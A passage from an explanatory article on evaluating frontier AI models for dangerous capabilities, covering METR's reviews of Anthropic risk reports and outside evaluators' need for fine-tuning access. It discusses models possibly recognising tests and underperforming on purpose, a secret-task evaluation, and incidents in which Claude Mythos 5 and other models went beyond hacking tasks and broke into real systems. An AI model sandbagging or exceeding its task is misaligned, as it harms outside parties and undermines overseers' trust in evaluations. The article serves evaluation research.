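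None of these examples involved training the model on the hazardous task. Anthropic decided against such training when it tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could complete a secret task unnoticed. The main published exception is still OpenAI's work on gpt-oss.

### What METR's reviews could check

Anthropic's August risk report covers models in use up to 15 July 2026, including Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model kept for internal use. Its first claim about misalignment is that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The evidence Mowshowitz lists is that, in tests, the models were bad at reasoning without writing it out, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising what they were doing.

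The argument assumes that the low scores on these dangerous-capability tests are accurate. Anthropic names this as a limitation and, by Mowshowitz's account, accepts that many of the report's other claims would fail if the assumption were false. Mowshowitz thinks it is probably true for now, but he objects that a model with strong covert abilities might also be good at recognising tests, and so could do badly on purpose. Evidence from inside the models reassures him somewhat, but not enough to settle the question.

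METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

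METR's agreement therefore depends on the same kind of evidence as Anthropic's claim. If better elicitation would have revealed much stronger covert abilities, the main reason for calling the risk low would weaken. Jurkovic and colleagues couldn't test that possibility because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They checked its reasoning but didn't try to beat Anthropic's scores themselves, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight".

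Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research, with more access. The first review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, covered the February 2026 report. METR didn't think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. For the August report, METR had the private version and a large amount of other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

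This kind of access can partly replace elicitation when the ability being tested is AI research. Anthropic's staff have good reason to get the most out of a model in their daily work, so records of that work may reveal more than a test with a fixed budget. No such records exist for making a pathogen, so testers have to do the elicitation themselves.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it describes the kinds of evidence that are missing. It also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

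### What an outside team would need

An outside team that wants to fine-tune a model needs much more than permission to ask it questions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access into three levels and match each to a standard in the EU Code:

| Access | What evaluators can do | Fine-tuning | Standard in the Code |
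|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Ask questions and read answers, possibly with refusals and filters removed | No | Best practice |
| Grey-box | Also see the probabilities behind each answer and some of the model's internal activity | Yes, on their own unfiltered data | State of the art |
| White-box | See and change the model's internal activity | Yes, with their own training objective | More innovative |

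The "unfiltered" condition matters because companies that let customers fine-tune a model can inspect the training data, and any sensible check would reject a set of worked answers about making pathogens. Evaluators therefore need an exemption from these checks as well as a training service. White-box access also lets evaluators choose what the training rewards, which METR could not do in its GPT-4 experiment.

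The match with the Code is the researchers' own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. They recommend grey-box access for a model that is a significant advance on earlier ones, so if they are right, evaluators should normally be able to fine-tune such a model. The Code calls for "adequate" access and mentions the model's internal activity only "as appropriate", so a company could defend giving less.

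Evaluators also need to know something about the original training. If the developer filtered out hazardous biology, evaluators should try training the model on it. If the developer had already trained the model heavily on hacking, more hacking puzzles may add little. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could disclose how much of the training data covered subjects with both harmless and dangerous uses, and how much of that data remained after filtering.

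Most evaluators get much less access and time. Charnock and colleagues report that companies often limit them to black-box access, share few technical details and give them days instead of weeks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the Code's 20 business days. In three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, build their own scaffolds or rerun tests that failed. They would be even less likely to have time to prepare hazardous training data, train several versions of a model and find out why one did badly.

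Time and access can't easily replace each other. In three days, a team could do little with a model's weights. Two months with an ordinary account would give the team time to refine its prompts, but it still couldn't find out what training would do.

The Code requires outside evaluations as well as internal ones, with two exceptions. A company can skip the outside evaluations if its model is no more capable or risky than one already judged acceptable. It can also skip them if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and can't find qualified evaluators. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty.

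On 15 October 2026, Anthropic went further with one group, announcing that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and office space. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. These conditions are much closer to what a fine-tuning test requires, though six people reviewing a whole company's risks would have little time to run one.

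### Why companies stop short

Security is a serious reason not to let outsiders fine-tune a model. A model trained to help with cyberattacks is dangerous, and so are the training data and any notes on bypassing safeguards. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators could leak these or misuse the model. Evaluators who work for several companies might also accidentally reveal one company's methods to another.

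Their answer is to keep the weights on the developer's servers and let evaluators train the model through a controlled interface. The developer can give evaluators temporary accounts, record what they do, or make them work in a secure room. Auditors and inspectors in other industries already accept such conditions. More advanced methods would let evaluators run computations on a model without seeing it, but these are probably still too slow and awkward for large-scale use.

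A developer that records what evaluators do can learn how to pass the next test. The Code forbids its signatories from storing or analysing evaluators' test runs without permission. The Commission can also order a company to turn off logging during the Commission's own evaluations. A workable arrangement might record who used the model and when, but keep the content of the tests private.

Besides the risk of a leak, the tests themselves can affect people and systems outside them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with its cybersecurity safeguards off and internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic also found four cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests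 by an evaluation partner, after a mistake gave the models internet access.

A model fine-tuned for hacking could do more damage in the same circumstances. That is a strong reason to isolate the test, and the UK institute no longer allows internet access by default. But it is a weaker reason to avoid fine-tuning, because the models in these incidents caused harm without special training.

Time and staff are more ordinary constraints. A long evaluation can delay a release, and the company's engineers have to support the evaluators while preparing the model for launch. The model may also change so much in 20 business days that the evaluators test an outdated version. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing on standard procedures in advance and appointing one person to coordinate. Evaluators could also prepare their data and training code on an older model, then repeat only the final training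 on the new one.

Cost is a stronger reason to skip some kinds of training than others. Reinforcement learning on tasks written by virologists could take months and cost millions, which few outside groups could pay. But a company that can afford to build a frontier model can afford a small run of supervised fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations, so cost can't explain leaving that out.

Companies can also argue that the extra training would add little, as it did for gpt-oss on hacking tasks. That result makes it more likely that a similar model would also gain little, but a company that has never tried the training on its current model can only predict the effect.

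Anthropic gave the opposite reason for not training Mythos Preview on the secret task, which was that the training would work too well and give an unrealistically high score. The two objections can't both apply to the same test, because training that adds little to the score won't exaggerate the danger. If training adds a lot, the company learns something about what someone who stole the model could do with it. Anthropic's concern is still reasonable when the danger comes from the model itself, since no thief will have trained it.

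Companies could easily provide some of the missing information. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders could interpret a company's results more accurately if they knew whether it had tested a fine-tuned version of the model. When METR evaluated an OpenAI model, it received a statement that its findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. A company could similarly state, for each test, whether it had fine-tuned the model, on what kind of data and for how long, without revealing anything that would help an attacker.
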